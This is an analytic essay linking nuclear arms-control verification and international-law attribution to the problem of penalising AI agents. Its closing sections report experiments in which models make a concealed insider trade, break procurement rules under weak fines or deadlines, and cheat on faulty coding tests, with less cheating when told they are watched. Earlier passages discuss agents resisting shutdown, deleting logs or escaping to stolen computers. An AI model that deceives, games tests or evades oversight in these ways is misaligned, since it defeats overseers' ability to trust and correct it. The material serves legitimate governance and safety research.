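The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, combines inspection with the possibility of severe penalties. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept *safeguards* by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency checks each country's accounts of its nuclear material, reviews the design of its facilities and sends inspectors to confirm what the country has declared. It aims to detect a diversion within about a month if the material could go into a bomb with little further processing. If the agency finds that a country has broken its safeguards obligations, the agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

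CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. The treaty may not account for all of this success, because many members may never have wanted a bomb. Statistical studies that try to separate the treaty's effect from its members' prior intentions have reached conflicting results, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The record also excludes states that leave the treaty before producing weapons, as North Korea did.

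North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. They soon found that its declared plutonium did not match their samples. When the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

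Inspection worked in this case, revealing the discrepancy 14 years before the test. After the withdrawal, the other parties had nearly four years to act, but the Security Council imposed its first sanctions only after the test. China feared the collapse of its neighbour, and a war would have endangered South Korea, so the available penalties risked serious harm to other countries as well as North Korea. Sanctions have since become much harsher, but they have not persuaded North Korea to give up its weapons. As in the model of a prize that survives discovery, a penalty imposed after the violator has obtained the prize is too late to prevent the decision and has to reverse it.

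The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers was meant to give other countries time to respond if Iran tried to build a nuclear weapon. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, could hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and had to remove about two thirds of its enrichment centrifuges. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Inspectors monitored the enrichment plants continuously and could demand access to undeclared sites, under a procedure meant to settle disputes within 24 days.

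The agreement also avoided the veto problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto only to bring the sanctions back. Iran accepted this to get relief from sanctions that were already hurting it.

In 2018 the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and imposed new sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran then had less to gain from compliance. Vindobona's *IAEA Urges Iran* (2025) recounts that Iran began to enrich uranium beyond 3.67 per cent after the withdrawal and eventually reached 60 per cent. A weapon needs about 90 per cent, but the last step is the quickest. Radio Farda's *آژانس* reports that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms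 of 60 per cent uranium, which by the IAEA's yardstick is enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Penalties can make compliance the better option only if the other side withholds them while a state complies.

On that day Israel began a 12-day military campaign, and the United States later bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in August 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, again damaged nuclear sites. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by November 2026 inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in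 20 years. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* describes a Council session on Iran at which Russia and China voted against even the agenda. The session went ahead because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, but either country could veto new sanctions.

The attacks may have destroyed much of Iran's capacity, but they also left outsiders less able to judge what remains. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. They have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the IAEA's inability to rule out a diversion of uranium is not evidence that one has occurred. But the other parties can no longer estimate breakout time or detection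 lag with confidence, so they do not know how much time the attacks gained.

### Inspection that helps an attacker

Iran may be reluctant to admit inspectors because it is hiding something. It may also fear that a report on what survived the bombing would help an enemy plan the next attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem has prevented many agreements. The paper calls it the *transparency-security trade-off*, because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker.

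In the model, one state might arm and another monitors it. In each period, the first state can invest in a secret weapons programme. Everyone learns immediately if the programme succeeds, but the monitoring state might not detect a failed attempt.

To take illustrative numbers, let the benefits in dispute be worth 10 in total. Without a deal, the states end up in conflict, which leaves 6 for the monitoring state and 2 for the other, and destroys the remaining 2. Successful arming would be worth 8 to the state that managed it. Each attempt costs 0.2 and has a 30 per cent chance of success, and the discount factor is 0.9. If *t* is the probability of detecting a failed attempt, a deal requires

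0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7*t*) × 2 ≥ 0.9 × 0.3 × (8 − 2) − 0.2.

The left-hand side is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses it. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The condition holds when *t* is about 0.7 or more.

Satellites and spies may achieve this level of detection without any help from the arming state. Otherwise that state has to admit inspectors, and what they learn could make attacking it more attractive. In this example, no deal is possible if access raises the monitoring state's expected value from conflict from 6 to more than about 6.4. If inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two states could agree on as much inspection as they needed. The punishment for cheating need not be worse than the conflict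 they would have had without a deal.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had ended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The most contentious sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that concealed weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

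Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is easier to accept than the second. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles at the many sites they visited, including palaces, but the United States invaded four months later. A government that wants to remove another may go ahead despite evidence of compliance, which gives the inspected state a further reason to doubt that openness will protect it.

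Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign spies could count the hulls. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscripts could quickly become soldiers, so limits on air and land forces would have required inspectors. France insisted on inspections to keep watch on Germany. Britain refused them, partly because they would have exposed how small its stocks of war material had become and made its guarantee to defend France look worthless.

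During the Cold War, satellites made it possible to monitor missile silos, as spies had earlier monitored battleships. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellite surveillance had improved. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was harder to verify because its missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Instead, the two sides agreed to give inspectors access to one missile factory and install a sensor there that recognised banned missiles without revealing the details of others. Both sides knew that this would miss some violations but considered the risk acceptable.

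The Soviet leadership had also changed by then, and its new members suspected that the army was hiding its own incompetence more than military secrets. Vaynman has since argued that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals willing to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases matter. But Coe and Vaynman chose the periods for their variety, not at random, so we can't use them to estimate how often the trade-off decides the outcome. Their emphasis on inspection also seems to conflict with the pooled studies, which found no benefit from transparency or oversight. This may be because those studies cover only treaties that already exist. If inspection mainly determines whether states sign an arms control treaty at all, its effect would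 not appear in them.

Inspections do not settle how to respond to a breach. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new missile, and in 2019 it withdrew. This ended the limits on both sides, so the penalty also hurt the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on breaches because it wants to protect the arms control process. The five-year delay between accusation and withdrawal fits this claim, but the American exit from the Iran agreement does not, since the inspectors had reported no breach of its limits.

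A neutral inspector that reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the trade-off, but Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides trust the inspector. The IAEA comes closest to this role. When it asked to visit the bombed sites in 2025, Iran's foreign minister accused the agency's director general of malicious intent, Radio Farda reported.

### Where the analogy with AI ends

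Daley thinks AI agreements can borrow methods from arms control, but considers it a poor guide to the strategic situation. Some nuclear agreements rested on parity, since each side could destroy the other and neither expected that to change. A side that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has no comparable reason for restraint.

Early detection also matters more when the banned item can be copied. Daley notes that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model comes too late to serve as a warning. Parties to the INF Treaty could watch missiles being crushed and know that those missiles would never return, but deleting a model in front of inspectors proves little because another copy may exist.

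Most of the objects covered by these treaties also did nothing until a person used them, so an inspector's count stayed valid until the owner acted. The Sverdlovsk leak is a partial exception, because the spores killed people without anyone deciding to release them. But the plant's staff knew how to contain anthrax, and an AI agent might look for a way around a new safeguard, which spores cannot do. Even if inspectors accounted for every chip in a data centre and found every declaration accurate, an agent running there could break into a foreign network the next day.

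## Legal arguments about penalising states, companies and AI systems

If an AI agent in a fully inspected data centre breaks into a foreign network, a penalty could fall on the agent, the company that runs it or the state that let the company operate. Legal scholars who discuss penalising AI systems usually focus on ordinary crime and commerce, but their arguments are also relevant to what a treaty could achieve.

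### Whether a sanction can deter a machine

The law controls people who act for others, such as employees and brokers, through rewards, supervision and penalties. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that penalties are poorly suited to AI agents. An agent does not by default value money, freedom or reputation, so it is unclear how fines, prison or disgrace could deter it. A user can still shut down an agent, but this may be disruptive if much depends on its work, and a capable agent might resist.

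Developers might train agents to value their own money or liberty, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest when handling someone else's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to avoid shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would be especially harmful under a treaty, because switching a system off is often the quickest way to end an unintended breach.

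Kolt adds that threats address motivation, whereas AI agents often fail because they lack competence. If a customer service agent misstates its company's policy because the question was unfamiliar, a threat would not have improved the answer. A threat also would not prevent an agent from mistaking a foreign hospital's server for a practice target.

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, are more optimistic about deterring one kind of machine. They imagine a trading agent that is told to maximise profit and discovers spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, in order to move the price. Nobody intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it, so no one can be blamed under criminal law. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that the law could still deter the agent if it is a *machina economica*, a machine that always chooses the action with the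 highest expected utility, because it would weigh the possible sanction before acting.

In their example, manipulation earns 10 units, minus 2 for lost reputation if detected, and honest trading earns 2. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, manipulation is worth 9.6 on average, so the machine manipulates. A sanction of 100 reduces this to −10.4, and the machine trades honestly. Any sanction above 38 would have the same effect. Nerantzi and Sartor want sanctions for crimes to exceed the offender's gain, so that crime is never profitable. They would still limit the size of sanctions, partly because the authorities might accuse the wrong agent and partly because an emergency can justify a normally criminal act.

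The argument depends on who sets the machine's utility function. In the model, the function reflects only the user's interests, and Nerantzi and Sartor would require whoever deploys the machine to make it take expected sanctions into account. But a company that profits from manipulation has a reason to give those sanctions too little weight. If the machine gave the sanction a third of its proper weight, manipulation would be worth 2.9, which is again more than honest trading.

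Under a treaty, the user might be a government. If a government has decided that a forbidden project is worth the sanctions, agents that share its utility function will reach the same conclusion, so they would add no restraint against a deliberate breach. They might prevent some unintended breaches, since an agent looking for the easiest way to achieve its goal would take into account the sanctions its government would face and might choose another way.

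This kind of deterrence may not last, because a developer who retrains the model, or a thief who steals it, can alter its parameters until sanctions no longer affect its choices. Copying the model weakens deterrence less if the utility function counts the user's losses, since a thousand copies whose fines come out of the same bank account will all try to avoid them. But if each copy counts only its own assets or its own termination, punishing one copy does not reduce the others' utility, and an agent that can launch new copies may accept the loss.

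The model also assumes that the machine cannot influence the chance of detection. With a sanction of 100, the machine gains from manipulation once that chance falls below about 8 per cent. An agent that can delete logs or act through other people's computers might be able to lower it that far, and a larger sanction would make concealment more valuable.

Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledge that such machines are still rare and exist mostly in laboratories and universities. An agent built on a language model generally has no explicit utility function to which a developer could add a fine, but developers can penalise it during training. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists negative rewards among the possible sanctions for AI agents that collude, along with restrictions on their access to other agents. A negative reward changes the system's parameters and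 therefore its later behaviour, so it is more like a repair than a threat. Only someone who controls the training can use it, so it is of little use to a foreign government.

Other agents could also impose sanctions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that agents report breaches they observe. Each agent that deals with the offender would respond to a verified breach by lowering the offender's standing in proportion, then restore it once the offender had put things right. According to the paper, nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents would change an agent's later conduct. Restricting an offender's access to other agents could still help, because it would limit the harm the offender can do even if its behaviour never improves.

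### The case for and against punishing AI

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and Sarch consider whether criminal law could punish an AI system directly. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online market. Swiss police seized it in 2015 after it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport for an exhibition. In that case, the law could have held responsible the people who supplied the money and hosted the exhibition. But if a similar program, designed to buy supplies for student rooms, learned to buy Ecstasy in a way that its developers could not reasonably have foreseen, there might be no guilty person to prosecute.

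Abbott and Sarch think punishing the program could deter others and express society's condemnation of the harm. Critics object that a machine cannot have a guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch respond that criminal law already punishes corporations and sometimes imposes strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind. They therefore think a coherent theory of punishing AI is possible.

Abbott and Sarch nevertheless advise against punishing AI systems. Doing so could confuse the basic concepts of criminal law and mislead people about who is responsible. It could also harm innocent people connected with the system, and encourage demands that machines with criminal responsibilities also have rights. They believe that modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with broader civil liability, would bring most of the same benefits with less disruption.

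Punishing an AI system would mainly deter people. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), which reviews the debate over such punishment, explains that punishing one system might discourage others from developing similar products. If a court orders a company to delete a model, the company loses what it spent on training, and its competitors see that loss. The same review cites a concern that corporations could shift responsibility onto AI systems whose punishment serves no purpose. A government accused of breaching a treaty could do something similar by publicly deleting the offending model while keeping a copy.

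The *AI Crime* project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law also concludes that punishment should fall on people. It compares AI agents to young children, who can act intentionally without being culpable, except that developers can intervene in an agent's decision-making in advance. The project would reserve punishment for people who fail to build in a compliance mechanism or who delegate carelessly. This would give companies and their managers a reason to take precautions, but would not ensure that the available precautions work.

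### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) argue that threats would be useless against a future AI whose goals conflict with human goals. People would want to switch it off or reprogram it, so it would have an incentive to resist, which would make people more eager to act first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack. The AI would already expect people to harm it as much as they could, so a threat of punishment would not deter it any further.

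The argument depends on the AI expecting to be shut down however it behaves. Suppose an AI values continued operation at 10, and breaking the rules means certain shutdown. If it faced a 95 per cent chance of shutdown even when it behaved well, it would lose only 0.5 by breaking the rules. If good behaviour reduced that chance to 20 per cent, it would lose 8. A developer who reliably kept well-behaved systems running might therefore make the threat of shutdown effective, at least for a system that valued continued operation. The developer would also create the motive to resist shutdown that worries Kolt.

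Salib and Goldstein propose letting such systems make contracts, own property and bring basic claims for harm. They reject a simple right not to be switched off, because people could not credibly promise to respect it and it would benefit the AI only at people's expense. Contracts can benefit both sides; for example, people might provide computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. If each side expected to gain more from years of trade than from an attack, peace would be in its interest. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

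Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI might use its wealth to displace people. They think trade could remain worthwhile long after AI surpassed people at every task, because an AI might still prefer to leave less valuable work to humans. They accept that the incentive to trade disappears once people have nothing useful to offer. Their proposal could also clash with an AI treaty, because an AI would most want to buy computing power, which the treaty might need to restrict. The prospect of trade would also not prevent breaches caused by incompetence.

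The threat of losing assets can deter an AI only if courts can identify which AI owns them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe a hypothetical homeowner who asks an AI agent to speed up the internet connection. The agent launches seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then some agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many separate agents took part.

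Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin identity*, which links an AI's action to a responsible person, from *thick identity*, which picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals so that a penalty can influence whatever made the decision. They consider thin identity necessary but insufficient. A store can screen and supervise its employees but cannot prevent all their crimes, so the law also punishes the employees. Arbel and colleagues think the law will similarly need to give AI agents incentives of their own.

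Their solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold assets, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A digital certificate would authenticate each of its actions, and the AI managing it could give subordinate agents limited permissions. Because AI systems need computing power and other resources to pursue almost any goal, Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to give control only to agents that share their goals. Badly organised A-corps would waste their resources and fail. Those that survived would behave like coherent agents and avoid breaking the law, because paying damages would use up resources they needed.

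*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) offers a related way to make AI agents accountable. People cannot easily change their fingerprints or replace everyone they know, so they struggle to escape a sanction by taking a new name. AI agents lack this "identity friction", so a legal system could require them to hold registered capital or insurance against the damage they might cause, or to use accounts that deactivate when empty.

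Registered assets might restrain commercial agents that need to keep operating legally. They would have less influence over an agent that had escaped to stolen computers or a military agent funded by the treasury. Owners might also register their A-corps in the country with the least demanding rules. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments could respond by controlling access to American markets and computing power. Thin identity would be the more immediately useful part of their scheme for a treaty, because victims of an intrusion first need to know whose agent was responsible.

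### Obeying from fear and from acceptance

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts two traditional explanations of why people obey the law. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin defined a law as a sovereign's command backed by the threat of a sanction. Oliver Wendell Holmes similarly advised lawyers to look at the law as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences for himself. The twentieth-century philosopher H. L. A. Hart emphasised that many people accept rules as standards for judging their own and other people's conduct, and follow them even when no one would punish a violation.

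Kolt sees three obstacles to relying on AI systems' fear of sanctions. Developers and users may not want systems to be built to respond to sanctions if they would lose profitable opportunities as a result. It may be impossible to disable an AI that is much more capable than people. Even a sanction that someone can impose may not deter a system whose motivations differ from those of people and companies.

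A system that accepted the law would comply even if violations were unlikely to be detected. It might also respect the purpose of a rule, whereas an agent seeking the largest legal profit would search for loopholes, some perhaps too complicated for people to notice. A treaty would benefit from both qualities, because negotiators cannot foresee everything an agent might try. Treaty-following AI could be a system that accepts the law, but it could also be a mechanical filter on actions.

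Kolt considers it an open question whether anyone can build a system that accepts the law in Hart's sense. Tests may not distinguish a system that accepts a rule from one that has learned to pass the test, because AI agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement but miss its purpose. Other parties would therefore have little way to check a government's claim that its agents were committed to a treaty. Even if a system did accept the treaty, whoever controlled the model could retrain it to disregard the treaty.

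Elias Carayannis and John Draper propose a universal peace treaty among states and suggest that it might influence a superintelligence itself. Penalties on governments would be unlikely to do this, but the treaty could conceivably enter a model's training data, or a developer might train the model to respect it. A system that studied human behaviour might also take a lasting peace as evidence that people keep their promises, and so expect less aggression from them.

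These effects are speculative. Training data also contain a long history of wars and broken treaties, and there is no clear reason why one more agreement should outweigh that history. Whether a developer could train a model to respect the treaty would depend on the training method. The treaty would also be a promise among states, so it would not assure an AI of how people would treat it. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a peace agreement between humans and AIs could provide that assurance, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. The treaty's effect on governments is easier to defend. If the treaty made governments less likely to build AI for war or order it to attack, it would reduce the danger without influencing any AI's motives.

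### When an AI agent's act counts as the state's

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The articles do not generally require intent or negligence. An escaped agent's intrusion would not breach a treaty that forbade governments to order AI intrusions, but it could breach one that forbade any intrusion by a government's AI systems.

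Attribution is simplest when a government body runs the agent. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, such as its army or ministries, is the state's conduct. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. An AI agent is not an official, so a court would probably treat it as equipment. A military cyber unit might then argue that a runaway agent's intrusion was an accident and not an act of the unit. The victim could reply that the unit chose to launch the agent and that the intrusion happened during the unit's official work. The articles do not settle the matter because they do not cover software that departs from its instructions.

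The conduct of private companies is harder to attribute to the state. Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private prison operator. Article 8 covers conduct that a state instructs, directs or controls. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court did not attribute all their conduct to it, because this support did not prove that it controlled the operations in which they committed abuses. By analogy, government subsidies or a licence to train a model would not by themselves make the conduct of a company's AI agent attributable to the state.

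Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for conduct afterwards by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own. After Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Iranian government endorsed the occupation, and the court held that the continuing occupation had become an act of the state. A government that publicly approved an AI intrusion and ordered it to continue could become responsible in the same way. Quietly benefiting from information stolen in the intrusion would be weaker evidence of adoption.

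Even if no attribution rule applies, the state may have breached a duty of *due diligence*, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The articles leave the content of such duties to treaties and other rules. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the court held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. It concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. A government that knew an agent was attacking foreign networks from its territory and did nothing would be in a similar position. If it did not know, the case would depend more on what the treaty required it to monitor.

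In 2001 the Commission also adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Under these articles, states should require prior authorisation, assess risks and notify countries that might be harmed. But the articles cover only harm caused through physical consequences, which may exclude the theft of data or the corruption of files. An AI treaty could fill this gap by specifying precautions such as containment tests, activity logs and immediate notice of an escape.

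A state might also plead *force majeure*, which under Article 23 excuses non-compliance when events beyond the state's control make compliance materially impossible. The excuse is unavailable if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk, so a government that authorised tests of an agent it knew might escape would have difficulty relying on it. The treaty could remove any doubt by stating that whoever permits such tests accepts the risk.

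AI agents that follow orders regardless of the law would also weaken the internal restraints on a government. A large secret operation normally requires officials, who may fear prosecution, dismissal or disgrace. Some may refuse to take part, and others may leak information or testify later. An AI agent has no career or reputation to protect. A state that used such agents instead of officials could avoid these risks and, if caught, could claim that an agent had acted on its own.

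Evidence may sometimes disprove this claim. Kolt observes in his earlier article that developers can make AI agents keep detailed records automatically. However, the accused state may control those records and could delete or alter them. In the Corfu Channel judgment, the court accepted that a victim who cannot gather direct proof in another state's territory may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. An AI treaty could go further and presume that an intrusion was deliberate unless the state hands over authentic records.

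A treaty could also attribute every act of a state's AI systems to that state, whether or not the state ordered it. The state would then gain nothing by denying that it gave an order, but it would also face penalties for genuine accidents. As the repeated game showed, severe retaliation for accidents can make deliberate breaches more tempting. The treaty might therefore require compensation and an immediate shutdown after any breach, and reserve harsher measures for a state that refuses to comply or conceals evidence.

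### How much care a penalty can buy

To see how far a penalty can reduce unintended breaches, suppose a state spends *x* on precautions such as better containment and stricter inspections. The chance of an unintended breach is

0.05 + 0.2/(1 + *x*).

With no precautions, the chance of a breach is 25 per cent. Let *F* be the penalty the state can expect if a breach occurs, allowing for the chance that nobody discovers it. The state chooses *x* to minimise its spending plus *F* times the chance of a breach. It keeps spending until one more unit would reduce the expected penalty by less than one unit, which gives *x* = √(0.2*F*) − 1 when *F* is at least 5.

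| Penalty if a breach occurs (*F*) | Spending on care (*x*) | Chance of a breach | Spending plus average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1 | 15% | 4 |
| 500 | 9 | 7% | 44 |
| 2,000 | 19 | 6% | 139 |
| 50,000 | 99 | 5.2% | 2,699 |

In this illustrative example, larger penalties bring diminishing benefits. Raising the penalty from 20 to 500 reduces the chance of a breach by eight percentage points, but raising it from 500 to 50,000 reduces the chance by less than two more. No penalty can bring it below 5 per cent while the state continues to run its agents, because penalties can only lead people to take precautions that exist, and the remaining risk comes from a control problem nobody knows how to solve.

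A large penalty might encourage research into the missing capability. If *F* is 500, a discovery that reduced the unavoidable risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would save the state an average of 20 per period. But a research project with a one-in-ten chance of making that discovery would be worth only 2 per period, and the state might wait for another country to fund it. A penalty could also lead a state not to run the agents at all. When *F* is 500, precautions and penalties together cost 44, so a state that gained 40 from running the agents would stop, while one that gained 60 would continue.

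The amount an offender can pay limits these effects. Suppose a company would go bankrupt if it had to pay more than 20. A penalty of 500 would influence it no more than a penalty of 20, so it would spend 1 on precautions, and the chance of a breach would be 15 per cent instead of 7. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay *judgment-proof*. Compulsory insurance would make more money available for victims, but it would improve safety only if the insurer could observe the company's precautions and charge careless companies more.

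States have more resources than companies, but there are limits on what others can take from them. Sanctions may be too costly for the countries that impose them, and a state already under heavy sanctions has less left to lose. The law also limits compensation to the harm that a breach caused. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, although the killings were not attributable to Serbia. The court awarded no compensation for this failure, because nobody had shown that proper efforts by Serbia would have averted the genocide. A state accused of careless AI supervision could argue that better supervision would not have stopped the AI system, and this defence is more plausible when less is known about how to control such systems.

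Governments can partly make up for a limited ability to pay by requiring precautions directly. In the example, a regulator could order the company to spend 9 on safety, which would reduce the chance of a breach to 7 per cent even though the company could not pay a penalty of 500. The regulator would need to know which precautions work and check that the company had taken them. The remaining 5 per cent would still be there.

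## Experiments on how AI systems respond to threats and rules

One of the easiest precautions a state could take is to tell an AI agent about a rule, a monitor or a fine. Researchers have begun to measure the effects of such messages. In a typical experiment, an agent built on a language model receives a task that is easier or cheaper to complete by breaking a rule. The researchers change a few words in the agent's instructions and count how often the agent breaks the rule.

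In an early example from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn varied the risk of discovery in a simulated trading study. According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its manager and then hid its reasons. Strong prohibitions reduced the deception but did not end it.

### Fines that lower compliance

Okamoto and colleagues had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose one of five suppliers of printer toner. Three suppliers lacked an environmental certificate, and the cheapest of these charged $2,800. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver. The assistant's instructions mentioned a state regulation on purchases over $1,000, either as a direct order to use certified suppliers or as a neutral statement that the regulation existed. The level of enforcement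 described in the instructions also varied. Each model faced each combination 25 times.

Compliance cost at least $2,400 extra. The smallest fine was also $2,400, with an audit described as "unlikely". If that means a 20 per cent chance, as the researchers assume, the expected fine was $480, so a company that cared only about money would break the rule. The largest fine was $7,200 with a "likely" audit, which they treat as an expected fine of $5,760.

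A small fine made the six models below less likely to comply under at least one wording, although on cost alone it should make compliance slightly more attractive.

| Share of choices that complied (%) | Direct order, no fine | Direct order, small fine | Neutral statement, no fine | Neutral statement, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
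| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 96 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |

Under a direct order, five of the twelve models complied every time, with or without the small fine. Compliance fell by only a few points in some of the other seven, which could be chance with so few runs, but Gemini's drop from 100 to 34 per cent was too large to be chance. Its compliance returned to 100 per cent when the fine was large and an audit likely.

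Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because the parents saw it as a price. Another explanation is that a model responds as if enforcement were serious until its instructions indicate otherwise. Either way, an agent told that a treaty's penalty is weak may comply less than one told only the rule. Okamoto and colleagues suggest hiding the size of fines from the most sensitive models. That would be difficult with a public treaty, since an agent with internet access could look up the penalty.

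News of actual enforcement had a strong effect. Under the small fine, Grok's compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent when its instructions said that another company had been fined. But an urgent deadline, which a government racing a rival would often give its agents, outweighed almost every other factor. Under the neutral wording and the small fine, the deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9 per cent or less. Adding an instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, restored Qwen 3.5 Flash's compliance to 100 per cent but left DeepSeek, MiniMax M2.7 and Gemma 4 at zero.

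Companies can download and run most of the twelve models themselves, and none was among the strongest systems of late 2026, so the exact percentages may not apply to frontier models. But overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent under identical conditions, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance. A treaty body therefore could not assume that a threat that worked on one country's agents would work on another's.

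*Law in Silico* (2025) used AI models to simulate people and found that simulated crime rates rose sharply when the prompt said that offenders rarely got into trouble, and fell as the stated punishment increased to several years in prison. This may show only that the models had learned how people respond to punishment.

### Penalties that allow for false alarms

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies AI sellers that lose reputation when customers complain. Honest sellers receive some unfounded complaints, so the proposed penalty starts only when complaints exceed the expected number of unfounded ones by a set margin. A seller could exploit this margin by lying just rarely enough to avoid the penalty.

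Suppose 5 per cent of honest sales lead to a complaint, and a seller is penalised only if complaints exceed 6 per cent of its sales. If customers complain about 80 per cent of dishonest sales, the seller can cheat in about 1.3 per cent of sales without being penalised. If they complain about only 30 per cent, it can cheat in 4 per cent. Similarly, a treaty that forgives occasional unintended breaches also lets some deliberate ones go unpunished, and it lets more through as detection gets worse.

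In the experiment, a language model instructed to exploit the margin failed because it lied so often that its reputation collapsed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the penalty did not make the model honest, and a more capable agent might calculate better.

### Telling an agent that someone is watching

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents tasks with faulty tests that no correct program could pass, so any agent that passed had cheated. When given no warning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 180 attempts, Opus 5.5 in 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 120.

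Ghosh then tried adding different single sentences to Sonnet's instructions on 60 tasks where it had previously cheated 22 times. Sonnet cheated 8 times when warned that an AI reviewer would read the transcript. It cheated 6 times when warned that a person would review the work, and also 6 times when told "This session is recorded." When given a plain rule against tailoring the program to the tests, it cheated once. Sonnet still passed ordinary tasks about as often as before.

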